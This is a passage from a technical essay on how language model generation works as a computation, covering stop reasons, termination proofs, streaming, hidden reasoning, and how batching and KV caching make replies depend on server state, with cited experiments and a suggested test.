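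Leaving out the check changes what the system computes. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The zookeeper fed the". The next word is equally likely to be "panda" or "lion", and the one after that "bamboo" or "meat". A model that predicts the two words separately gives each option a probability of one half, so half the time it pairs "panda" with "meat" or "lion" with "bamboo". The paper trains the model using a second model's evaluations of whole stretches of text, so that it produces several tokens at once where they are easy to predict and one at a time where they are hard.

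### Diffusion language models

A *diffusion language model* doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks, and each pass yields a probability distribution for every blank. The software fills in some of them and runs the network again on the partly completed text. The signature of a pass is now

(text with blanks) → (one distribution for each blank)

Such a pass does as well on the five questions as an ordinary one, but it does not predict "the next token", and the software decides how many tokens it contributes. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) presents one model that can generate text from left to right or by filling in blanks. If it fills in one blank per pass, a block of 32 tokens takes 32 passes. It can also fill any selection of blanks in one pass, but those tokens then become part of the context for the rest, so the final text may differ from what filling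 one blank at a time would have produced.

The problem is the same as in the panda and lion example. Software that fills several blanks at once usually treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. *Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says this approximation is close when the model is nearly certain of each token. Otherwise, quality suffers. *Learning to Couple* (2026) tested a diffusion model called Dream on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with answers of 128 tokens. Dream solved 50.3% of the problems when it filled in two tokens per pass, 42.8% with four and 32.7% with eight. The paper's own training method raised the eight-token figure to 39.3%. Such losses explain why leading diffusion models, according to *Divide and Conquer* (2026), still tended to produce one token per pass in practice.

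The two approaches can also work together. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* is about systems in which a diffusion model drafts a block of tokens and an ordinary language model checks them. A single reply then comes from two kinds of pass with different signatures.

### The verdict on form

A forward pass is a function of its input, with no hidden state to add, whether it yields one distribution or several. Someone who says "the model is just a function" and means a single pass is right. But the user who asked about rain in Lisbon wanted an answer, not a probability distribution. At one distribution per pass and 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the exchange involved 16 million probabilities, and the user saw none of them. Code outside the network had to choose the tokens, join them and stop at the right point to produce the answer.

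## Testing the full generation and what ends it

The loop of passes and token choices turns probabilities for single tokens into probabilities for whole replies.

### A distribution over whole replies

Let x be the input, y a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and s the stop token. The probability of the reply is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) · p(s | x, y)

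One generation is one random draw from this distribution. (Here p already includes any adjustment, such as temperature, that the software makes before it chooses a token.)

Without the last factor, the product would be the probability that the reply begins with y. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after a yes-or-no question, and then gives the stop token 0.5. The one-word reply "Yes" has probability 0.3, and all longer replies that start with "Yes" share the other 0.3. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) shows that the stop token's probability is the chance that the string is exactly the text so far, given that it starts with that text.

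In the simplest case, with no tools and nobody watching the text appear, a generation does almost as well on the five questions as a forward pass. Everything the text depends on is available at the start, as long as the input includes the sampling settings, the length limit and the seed for the random choices. If the software always picks the most probable token, it needs no seed, and the generation is a function from text to text. No input arrives partway, and the generation affects nothing outside the software before the text is ready. The KV cache may outlive the generation, but only to save time. The remaining question is what ends it. A forward pass ends after its last layer, but a generation can end in several ways, some of which leave the reply incomplete.

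### What a stop token does

A network learns where the stop token belongs the same way it learns where any other token belongs. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) ended every training sequence with a stop token and trained their models to predict each next token, including the stop token.

Choosing the stop token has no effect on the network. If the software appended that token to the text and ran another pass, the network would produce another distribution, and the loop could continue. A chat model might well go on to write a made-up user message.

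Du and colleagues model generation as a process that runs forever, so a sequence may contain several stop tokens (s), as in a b s c s d d …. They then apply a separate rule that keeps only what comes before the first stop token, here a b. In a real product, the serving software applies that rule.

### Seven ways for a generation to end

Because ordinary software ends the loop, it can also stop the loop for other reasons. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven for Claude models. In the table, the *caller* is the developer whose program sends the request, and the *operator* is the company that runs the model.

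| Stop reason | What happens | Who decides | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end (`end_turn`) | The model completes its response | The model | Finished |
| Token limit (`max_tokens`) | The response reaches the length limit in the request | The caller | Cut |
| Stop sequence (`stop_sequence`) | The model writes a phrase that the caller listed in advance | The caller picks the phrase, and the model writes it | Finished if the phrase really marks the end |
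| Tool call (`tool_use`) | The model calls a tool that the caller has to run | The model | A finished call, but not yet an answer |
| Paused turn (`pause_turn`) | A loop that runs tools on Anthropic's servers reaches its limit, by default 10 rounds | The operator | Cut |
| Refusal (`refusal`) | A safety classifier, which checks for content that breaks Anthropic's policies, steps in | The operator | Cut, or empty |
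| Full context window (`model_context_window_exceeded`) | The input and the response fill all the space the model has for text | A physical limit | Cut |

Only the natural end and the tool call show that the model itself completed a piece of output. Whether output that ends at a stop sequence is finished depends on how well the caller chose the sequence. If a caller asks for a list followed by the word "STOP" and uses that word as the stop sequence, the list will be finished unless "STOP" appears in one of the items and cuts it short.

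A refusal can be finished or cut off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals by a classifier from those the model writes itself, which arrive as standard text. If the model writes "I can't help with that" and then produces a stop token, the refusal is a finished output. When a classifier stops a reply partway, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

A finished output can still be a bad one. Random sampling can pick the stop token even when it is improbable, just as it can pick an odd word. Anthropic also warns of replies that end naturally after two or three tokens with no content, typically after a tool result. It advises against sending a completed response back with nothing added, because the model has already ended that response and will end it again. A reply that was cut off will usually continue if resumed from the same point, because there is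 more to write.

A generation cut off by the token limit can also contain everything the caller wanted. In an example from Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the caller asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", starts the model's reply with "The answer is (" and sets the limit to one token. The model supplies the letter, and the limit ends the generation. The whole generation is one forward pass followed by one choice of token.

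### How often a length limit cuts a reply

Suppose the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.01 at every step. The chance that it writes n tokens without stopping is 0.99ⁿ, so with a limit of 300 tokens the software truncates

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9% of the outputs. Without a limit, a generation would take 100 tokens on average, counting the stop token. Doubling the limit to 600 reduces the truncated share to 0.24%, and a limit of 1,375 reduces it to about one in a million, but no limit reduces it to zero.

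One in a hundred of the truncated outputs is in fact complete. The next token would have been the stop token, but the software ended the loop before the model could produce it. The caller cannot tell these outputs from the others by their stop reason.

Real stop probabilities are tiny in the middle of a sentence and can be close to 1 after a complete answer. The share of truncated replies therefore depends on how long answers to a given kind of question tend to be.

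### Resuming a cut reply

Suppose the limit cuts a reply after its first 300 tokens, u, and the caller wants the rest, v. The *chain rule* of probability lets us split the product for the whole reply at any point:

p(u, v, s | x) = p(u | x) · p(v, s | x, u)

The first factor is the chance that the first request produces u. The second is the chance that a new request with input x followed by u produces v and then stops. Every token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so cutting a reply and resuming it gives the same distribution over replies as generating it without a cut. This holds only if both requests use the same model and sampling settings and the second starts from the same tokens of x and u, since a tokenizer can sometimes split the same text in more than one way.

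We therefore learn nothing about the reply from where it was cut. The same text may come from one request or five, depending on the length limit. Anyone who counts each request as a complete input-output step is partly counting the caller's settings.

A caller who adds "please continue" gets something else. If c stands for those words and the markers around them, the second factor becomes

p(v, s | x, u, c)

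which generally differs from p(v, s | x, u). The model is now answering a new message about an interrupted text. The software company Atlassian has seen the difference in practice. Its suggested prompt tells the model that it was interrupted, repeats the original instruction and supplies the partial output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically either resumes the text or explains why the earlier output already did what the instruction asked. An explanation of that kind would make no sense in the middle of an uninterrupted reply.

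Callers can't always avoid this. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a developer using Claude 4.5 or an earlier model can recover an interrupted reply by starting a new reply with the partial text, which the model then continues. With Claude 4.6 and later, the developer has to send a user message that contains the partial text and asks the model to continue from there. An ordinary reply from these later models therefore can't be resumed exactly, even though doing so is mathematically possible.

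Restarting a truncated reply from the beginning also changes the distribution of replies. Suppose a caller discards every truncated reply in the example above and repeats the request without a limit. The final reply is longer than 300 tokens only if both draws are long, which happens in 0.24% of cases (0.049 × 0.049) instead of 4.9%. If more thorough answers tend to be longer, the caller gets fewer of them. Sometimes there is no good alternative to restarting. For example, Anthropic advises developers to retry with a higher limit when the old one has cut off a tool call partway through.

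### Whether a generation has to end

Without any limit, a generation might never end. Du and colleagues call a model *tight* if it produces a finite string with probability 1. One of their examples is a model that writes only the letters a and b. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write another b. The total probability of all finite strings is

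0.1 + 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.7² · 0.1 + … = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

In the other two thirds of cases the model writes b forever.

That model fails because its stop probability is zero after a b. A model can also fail when its stop probability is positive at every step. In another example from the same paper, the stop probability at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), starting from t = 0, so the first four values are roughly 0.5, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. These values fall so quickly that the probability that the model ever stops is only about 0.70.

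If the stop probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also approach zero, but slowly enough. The chance that the model is still writing after n steps is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

This shrinks to zero, so the model is certain to stop eventually, although the average length of its output is infinite.

A model is tight exactly when its chance of stopping, given that it has not stopped earlier, is 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all the steps. This chance is hard to calculate because it averages over every possible text so far. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore also gives a test that needs only a lower bound on the stop probability, one that depends on the length of the text and not on its content. If the lower bounds add up to infinity over all the steps, the model is tight.

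Du and colleagues use this test to prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Because the number of layers is fixed, the final vectors stay within a bounded region, however long the text. The scores computed from them are therefore bounded too, so softmax gives the stop token at least a fixed probability ε > 0 at every step. The chance of writing n tokens without stopping is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. But ε may be too small for the proof to put a useful limit on the length. If ε is one in a trillion, the average could be as high as a trillion tokens.

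The theorem also assumes that the software draws from the whole distribution, but software often leaves out the less likely tokens. Suppose that after a b, the two-letter model now writes another b with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. This version is tight, but software that always picks the most probable token never stops, because after every a it chooses another a, which has probability 0.7 against 0.2 and 0.1 for the other options.

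Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen with several common methods, including always taking the most probable token, drawing from the k most probable tokens, and *nucleus sampling*, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Their proof constructs a network that always ranks the stop token last.

They also found the problem in trained networks. They used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights that had been trained further on Wikipedia text. They gave it the first ten tokens of a passage and always took the top token. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. With the same method, two older kinds of network failed to end within 1,500 tokens in about 12% and 1.5% of cases, but they always ended when the software drew from the full distribution. Changing GPT-2 so that its stop probability could only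 rise eliminated unfinished texts but made the model worse at predicting text. GPT-2 is so much weaker than current models that we can infer little about their failure rates from these results.

Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the default nucleus threshold on the company's recent models as 0.99, and those models reject any other value. The stop token can therefore drop out of the candidates when it is very improbable, so the proof for transformers no longer applies as it stands. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, because a good model ranks the stop token near the top once it has finished its answer. Still, only the token limit and the size of the context window guarantee that a generation ends.

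### Streaming and interruption

Many products *stream* a reply, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. Streaming needn't change the text. Anthropic's software for developers can collect the pieces into a complete message identical to the one a request without streaming returns.

But streaming does change the answers to two of the five questions. A user who dislikes the first few lines can press the stop button, which is an input that arrives before the output is complete and depends on what the model has already written. Brock's component S₁ allowed the same kind of input by sending its first number early. In an ordinary streamed reply, stopping is the only input the model can receive before the output is complete.

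A reader can also act on a reply before it is complete. Suppose a reply starts with a command that deletes old files and ends with a warning to back them up first. If the connection fails between the two, a reader who has already run the command may have lost files they needed. The reader can't tell early on that the reply will be cut off, because the stop reason arrives only near the end of the stream. If the server becomes overloaded, an error message may arrive partway through instead.

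Anthropic's list of stop reasons doesn't include a user pressing the stop button. Pressing it cuts off the generation at a point the user chose, but the resumption argument still holds because p(v, s | x, u) does not depend on why the generation stopped after u.

In one situation, streaming does change the text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional feature that passes a request to a second model when a safety classifier stops the first. In a streamed reply, the second model continues from the text that the first has already written. If the first model, A, wrote u and the second, B, writes v, the probability of the joint reply is

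p_A(u | x) · p_B(v, s | x, u)

Without streaming, the service drops u and the second model answers from the beginning. The same request can therefore produce text from both models or from only one, depending on whether the output is streamed.

This feature also carries state between requests. For about an hour, the service keeps a record of which model took over and usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. A developer who repeats a request with the same text may therefore get a reply from a different model. Such a generation can be treated as a function only if the service's record counts as part of the input.

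### Reasoning text that the user does not see

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Claude models, this reasoning is part of the generation. It counts towards the token limit, and callers pay for it as output even if they never see it. With a limit of 300 tokens, 250 tokens of reasoning leave 50 for the answer. Callers cannot turn reasoning off in several of the newest Claude models.

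Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. The caller can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but many models return an empty field by default. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the response includes the number of output tokens used for reasoning, so a developer can still tell how long the reasoning was.

If r is the reasoning and a is the visible answer, then the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it:

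p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Two identical answers may therefore have come from quite different reasoning, and the user has no way to tell.

Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to resume an answer that was cut off. If a limit stops the answer after its first part, u, the correct continuation depends on x, r and u, but the caller can read only x and u. Anthropic partly solves this by returning an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the caller can send back for the server to decrypt. This helps only if the reasoning was complete, because a developer cannot recover an interrupted reasoning block.

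The model writes the reasoning during the generation, so the reasoning is not a hidden input to it. If the unit starts later, at the first visible word, the reasoning becomes a hidden input, because the answer depends on it and the user's message does not contain it. This shorter unit fails the first of the five questions unless the reasoning counts as part of its input.

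## Checking whether batching and caching add hidden inputs

The conclusions about the forward pass and the generation assumed exact arithmetic. Real servers round their results, process many users' requests together and reuse results stored from earlier requests. If any of this can change a reply, the reply depends on something outside the user's request, which includes the text, the sampling settings and the seed. The model stays the same throughout.

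### Why a cache should change nothing

At each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every position. For a later position, it compares that position's vector with the keys to determine each value's weight, then adds up the weighted values. The KV cache stores these keys and values.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, gives the argument that stored keys and values are as good as new ones:

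1. Because attention looks only backwards, the key and value at position i depend only on the weights and the tokens x₁ to xᵢ, whatever text comes later.
2. A stored copy therefore equals what the network would compute again from the same opening text.
3. Later passes work with the same numbers either way, so they yield the same probabilities.

The software still has to number the new tokens correctly and let them attend to all of the stored text. The argument also covers only a *prefix*, the opening part of a text. If someone processes two documents separately and joins their caches, the later document's keys and values contain no information from the earlier one, so the output can change.

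Zhang checked the argument on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote the same 24 tokens with and without a loaded cache when it always picked the highest-scoring token. The scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to rounding.

The argument holds regardless of who sent the text, so a server can also reuse a cache for a different request with the same opening, which is called *prefix caching*. If a travel app puts the same ten pages of instructions before every user's question, the server can process the instructions once and then only the questions. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM, an open-source serving program, does this. vLLM cuts the input into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, computes a short fingerprint of each block and reuses any stored block whose fingerprint matches. When space runs out, it discards the blocks that have gone unused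 the longest.

Some operators also keep stored results in a cache shared by many machines. The server looks up these results by a key made from the prefix and other details. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that this key determines which requests count as equivalent. A badly designed key could therefore give one request the stored results of another. That would be an ordinary software bug, and the argument above applies only when there are none.

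According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, the feature affects the speed and cost of the output but not its content. This is correct in exact arithmetic.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After each addition the computer rounds the result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with three numbers:

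(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the top line, 0.1 is too small to show up next to 10²⁰, so rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. In the same article, adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different results, although their true total is zero.

A forward pass contains billions of additions. To save time, the chip splits long sums into parts, works on the parts in parallel and then combines them. Splitting a sum differently changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the final scores. Usually this has no visible effect, because the leading token is well ahead of the others. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one in front, and every later pass then continues from a different text.

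### Other people's requests

Servers usually run several requests through the network together in a *batch*, because fetching the weights from memory once for all of them takes less time than fetching them separately for each. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment on how batching affects the output. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the software always chose the most likely token. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long.

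The 1,000 runs produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab traced this kind of variation to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The *kernels*, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip, split their sums differently for small and large batches. Engineers often blamed the chip's many parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations in a normal forward pass give identical results when repeated on identical data.

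The server is therefore deterministic if its input is the full set of requests it is handling, but each user supplies only one of them. No text from one user's request enters another's reply, but the other requests can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Requests can also join or leave the batch between two passes of the same generation, so part of this hidden input can arrive after the reply has begun.

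*Batch-invariant* kernels fix this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

Developers have since built the idea into SGLang, another open-source serving program, as a deterministic mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average with the two faster of the three attention kernels tested. At launch, it supported prefix caching with only one of the three.

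A mode labelled batch-invariant may still produce output that depends on the batch. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, and its documentation lists Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct among the models its developers verified. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) ran that model on ten prompts, each once alone and once as a batch of two copies. The text matched on only seven prompts.

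How often batching changes a reply depends heavily on the prompt and the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B by itself and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed only in the batch of eight copies, where it differed from token 58 onwards. This difference did not recur when Verma repeated the whole comparison five times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave three or four different replies each time.

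### Cached against recomputed text

Isolating the effect of the cache requires removing the effect of batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran one request at a time, always chose the most probable token and changed only whether the server could reuse stored prefixes. It used 80 tasks from a benchmark in which a model works through several user messages by calling tools. Each episode took about ten requests, and each request contained the whole transcript so far, which is the case prefix caching is meant for. The ten configurations combined three open models, two serving programs and several levels of *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

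With reuse off, a second run of all ten configurations produced the same 277,280 tokens as the first, with exactly the same probabilities. Under these conditions, the server's output behaved as a function of the request.

Many episodes went differently with cache reuse on. The table shows how often the cached and recomputed versions differed for the model Qwen2.5-7B running on llama.cpp, a serving program. The episode figures are averages over ten random task orders.

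| Bits per weight (nominal) | Tool-use episodes that differed | Single maths problems that differed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 48.0% |

The likely reason is that the two versions group the same work differently. When a model writes a reply, the server computes the keys and values one token at a time. If it has to recompute them for the next request, it processes the tokens in large groups, and the kernels add numbers in a different order.

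As expected, the differences appeared at near-ties. In the four-bit model, using the server's cache changed 5 of the 9 tokens whose lead over the runner-up (the difference in score before softmax) was below 0.03, and none of the 8,038 tokens with a lead above 3. Quantization hardly made near-ties more common, but it increased the typical change in the lead from 0.028 at 16 bits to 0.16 at four bits. Converting the four-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which ran almost the same values through the 16-bit kernels, reduced the share of changed episodes to 33.4%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from how llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights, and other software may behave differently.

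A further experiment separated dependence on the cache from randomness. It ran each of 100 maths problems twice with the cache and twice without, restoring the cache to a known state each time. Repeated runs of the same version gave identical replies on every problem, at every level of quantization and in three separate sessions. But the cached and uncached replies differed from each other on 2 of the 100 problems at 16 bits and on 43 at four bits. The request and the contents of the cache together fully determined the cached reply.

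Those contents depend on what the server did earlier. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a second store of whole conversations and picks the one whose opening best matches the new request. Rerunning the same 80 episodes on the same server changed 31 of them with this store on, but only the first with it off. That episode changed because the earlier run had started with an empty cache.

Lorup tested the role of the cache more directly by swapping caches. The main experiment gave 200 difficult science questions to a model with 14 billion weights. For each question, it compared the cache the model had built while writing its reasoning with one the server computed afresh from the same tokens. In a 16-bit format, the text that followed differed in 166 of the 200 cases, typically after about 88 tokens. In a 32-bit format, which rounds far more finely, the text never differed.

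Lorup then swapped the two caches and changed nothing else. In all 67 cases tested where the texts had differed, 24 with one version of the model and 43 with a later one, the continuation followed the cache. A real cache therefore contains rounding errors from the way the server built it, which the tokens do not contain. The earlier point that anyone with the tokens and the weights could recompute the cache is strictly true only in exact arithmetic.

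### Whether the answers get worse

Different text is not necessarily worse, but one study, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026), found a consistent effect on accuracy. It compared three models with and without a KV cache on school maths problems, using 16-bit arithmetic. This comparison was more extreme than the others because the version without a cache recomputed the whole text for every new token. The two versions wrote different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs, and the cached version was more accurate in eight of nine conditions.

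The other studies found many changed texts but no clear change in accuracy:

| Study | Replies that differed | Accuracy with the cache minus accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Chodavarapu and Xu | 100% | −0.2 to +4.8 percentage points |
| Lorup | 83% | −1.0 point, within the range of chance |
| *Same Request, Different Answer*, maths problems | 3.5% to 48% | +0.46 points, within the range of chance |
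| Verma, paired test | 34% to 47% | −0.1 to +0.9 points, small next to the variation between samples |

Chodavarapu and Xu's result deserves less weight. Their models solved only 1% to 7% of the problems, partly because a limit of 128 tokens cut some answers short, so small differences in format or length could affect the score. In a control experiment, the differences disappeared when they switched to 32-bit arithmetic, as they did for Lorup. But the 16-bit version in that control had a flip rate of only about 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 100%. In one model, the internal vectors of the two versions were almost unrelated after the first layer, which is far more than rounding normally causes, so the two versions may also have differed in some other way.

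Verma shows that accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. In a first comparison, turning on prefix caching changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts, depending on the model. A paired test then compared answers to the same questions with caching off and on. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right, so the changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

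These results come from testing open models, most of them fairly small, on a few tasks. They don't suggest that caching makes models worse on average, but they don't rule out an effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

### How serious the failure is

An ordinary server has the form of the wristwatch with its memory added:

(request, server state) → (reply, new server state)

The server state includes the cache and the other requests in the batch, but not the software, which also has to stay fixed. Verma changed only the attention kernels inside vLLM and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts, while repeated runs with the same kernels differed on fewer than 1%.

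If only the request counts as the input, a generation on such a server fails the first of the five questions, because its output also depends on things outside the request. It also fails the fourth, because it leaves a cache that can change a later reply. Calling the cache "only saved work" is therefore slightly wrong for real hardware.

This matters more for claims about the exact text than for claims about the probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the difference between their scores shifts by 0.028, the typical change at 16 bits, their probabilities become 50.7% and 49.3%. Software that samples at random would hardly behave differently, and its replies already vary much more from the sampling alone. Software that always takes the top token would pick whichever token the shift favored, so the shift can change the reply. The request therefore nearly determines the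 distribution over replies, even where it does not determine the reply.

In an agent episode, small differences have more chances to matter. At 16 bits, the cache changed 3.5% of single maths problems. If each of ten requests had that chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changed would be

1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

which is not far from the 37.4% measured for whole episodes. The calculation is rough, because the tasks were different. But a changed token in a tool call can fetch different data, and everything after it then starts from a different transcript.

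Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, and an investigator resends the logged request to find out why. The model may now choose a harmless action, even though the request and weights are the same. The investigator would also need the server's state, but services rarely reveal more of it than the number of tokens read from the cache. But a company that only wants to know how often its model answers correctly can usually ignore this problem and report the uncertainty in its average.

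Some of the variation can be removed with little slowdown. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, turning off llama.cpp's store of whole conversations raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while recomputing every prompt took 0.871 seconds. But turning off the store doesn't remove the difference between results from cached and recomputed text. Removing that difference requires either recomputing every prompt or using kernels that give the same result both ways.

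### A test to run

Someone who has access to a model can check for hidden inputs by sending the same request under four conditions:

| | Cold cache | Warm cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | No stored prefix, no other requests | Stored prefix, no other requests |
| **Under load** | No stored prefix, many other requests | Stored prefix, many other requests |

1. Choose a prompt of at least 5,000 tokens that calls for a long answer. Services don't cache short prompts. The minimum on recent OpenAI models is 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives minimums from 512 to 4,096, depending on the model. A long answer contains more near-ties.
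2. Set the temperature to zero if the service allows it.
3. Run each condition several times, and restore the cache to the intended state before every run.
4. Compare the tokens, and their probabilities if the server reports them, and note the first position where they differ.

If all the cold runs give one reply and all the warm runs give another, the cache is a hidden input. If the replies change only when the server is busy, batching is the likely cause. If they vary even when the request runs alone with a cold cache, another cause is involved, such as random sampling or a software change. A harder test under load, borrowed from LMSYS, mixes short and long prompts in one batch or uses prompts that share openings of different lengths.

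The cache's state needs checking because a server's report of it can be wrong. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache intact. A version of vLLM reported no cached tokens while its log showed heavy cache use. Restarting the server is safer and took 2.2 seconds in that study.

The test is less conclusive on a commercial service, because an outsider can't stop other customers from using it. On recent OpenAI models, a developer can at least switch caching off for a request, or fill the cache in advance without generating a reply. Anthropic reports how many tokens each request wrote to and read from the cache, and by default an entry expires five minutes after its last use. But OpenAI sends requests to different machines depending on load, and warns that a request billed at the cached price may not have reused the stored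 keys and values.

If the same model gives different replies to the same request at temperature zero, even once, the request was not the whole input. Matching replies don't rule out a hidden input, because the prompt may not lead to any close ties between possible next tokens, as Verma's five repeats on Qwen3-8B suggest.

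## Testing the chat session

Every reply in a chat session is a separate generation, so software has to supply the earlier messages and replies each time. Where that software stores them determines whether one request contains everything the reply depends on.

### Who keeps the transcript

Developers send requests to Claude models through the Messages API. Anthropic describes it as stateless, meaning that the caller keeps the transcript and sends all of it with every request. In the Lisbon exchange, the request with the question about what to wear also contains the question about rain, the tool call, the forecast and the first answer. Developers can also include earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model continues the conversation from them.

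OpenAI supports this arrangement too, but its servers can also store the transcript. The caller then sends only the new message and the identifier of either the previous response or a *conversation object*, a stored record that grows with every message and reply.

Let h be the transcript so far, u the user's new message and a the reply. Both designs can draw the reply from the same distribution,

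p(a | h, u)

but the requests differ:

- With a resent transcript, the request is (h, u).
- With a stored transcript, the request is (identifier, u), and the server looks up h.

The earlier text is part of the model's input even when the caller sends only an identifier, and OpenAI still charges for it. If each message has 50 tokens and each reply has 250, the transcript is 15,000 tokens long after 50 exchanges, but the inputs to the 50 generations add up to 370,000 tokens.

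The model's computation can be the same in both designs, apart from small effects of caching, but the request alone is a complete input only in the first design. A request with an identifier fails the first of the five questions unless the server's record counts as part of the input.

The effect of sending the same message twice with the same identifier also depends on the kind of identifier. A response identifier refers to a fixed point in the conversation, so the two replies are draws from the same distribution. A conversation identifier refers to a record that includes later turns, so the second copy of the message comes after the first copy and its reply.

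A complete request may still contain text the caller can't read, because OpenAI and Anthropic return encrypted reasoning for the caller to send back with the visible text.

### The five questions

As a unit, the whole session, from the first message to the last reply, fails the first two questions. Only the first message exists at the start, and later messages can depend on the replies, as the question about what to wear in Lisbon did.

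The chat session also fails the third test, because nothing inside the session ends it. A stop token ends one reply, but the session lasts until the user stops writing, and the user may add a message three weeks later. No one can say in advance what the session's final output will be. The last reply is a poor choice because it is often just "You're welcome". The list of all the replies is better, but it is complete only if the user never writes again.

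The chat session also fails the fifth test, because the user can act on each reply before the model writes the next one, just as a reader can act on the first lines of a streamed reply.

A session can pass the fourth question, about carried state, if the next session starts with an empty transcript.

Requirements for a chatbot also have the form that Manna and Pnueli gave to specifications of reactive systems. "It never shows one customer's address to another" is a safety property, and "every question eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. A company might also require that once a user asks for French, the replies stay in French until the user asks for another language. Such requirements concern the order of events during a session and apply to sessions of any length.

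### Whether a session is one long input in pieces

One could object that it makes no difference whether the input arrives in pieces. A user with five things to say can say them in one message or in five, so a session is only a slow way of delivering a long input. This is true of the program that collects names and then sorts them, because it shows the user nothing until it has all the names.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared the two kinds of delivery directly. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces that together gave the same information. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each of 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini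 2.5 Pro, received them in three ways:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a list
- at most one piece per message, with a reply from the model after each

With ten runs for each combination, the experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models given the list achieved 95.1% of their score with the original instruction, so the rewording had little effect. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered the score by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time from the original instruction, 86.5% from the list and 46.0% from the pieces sent one by one.

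One of the maths problems shows how this can happen. A boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "3 hours" and has to abandon it. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early and then rely too heavily on what they wrote.

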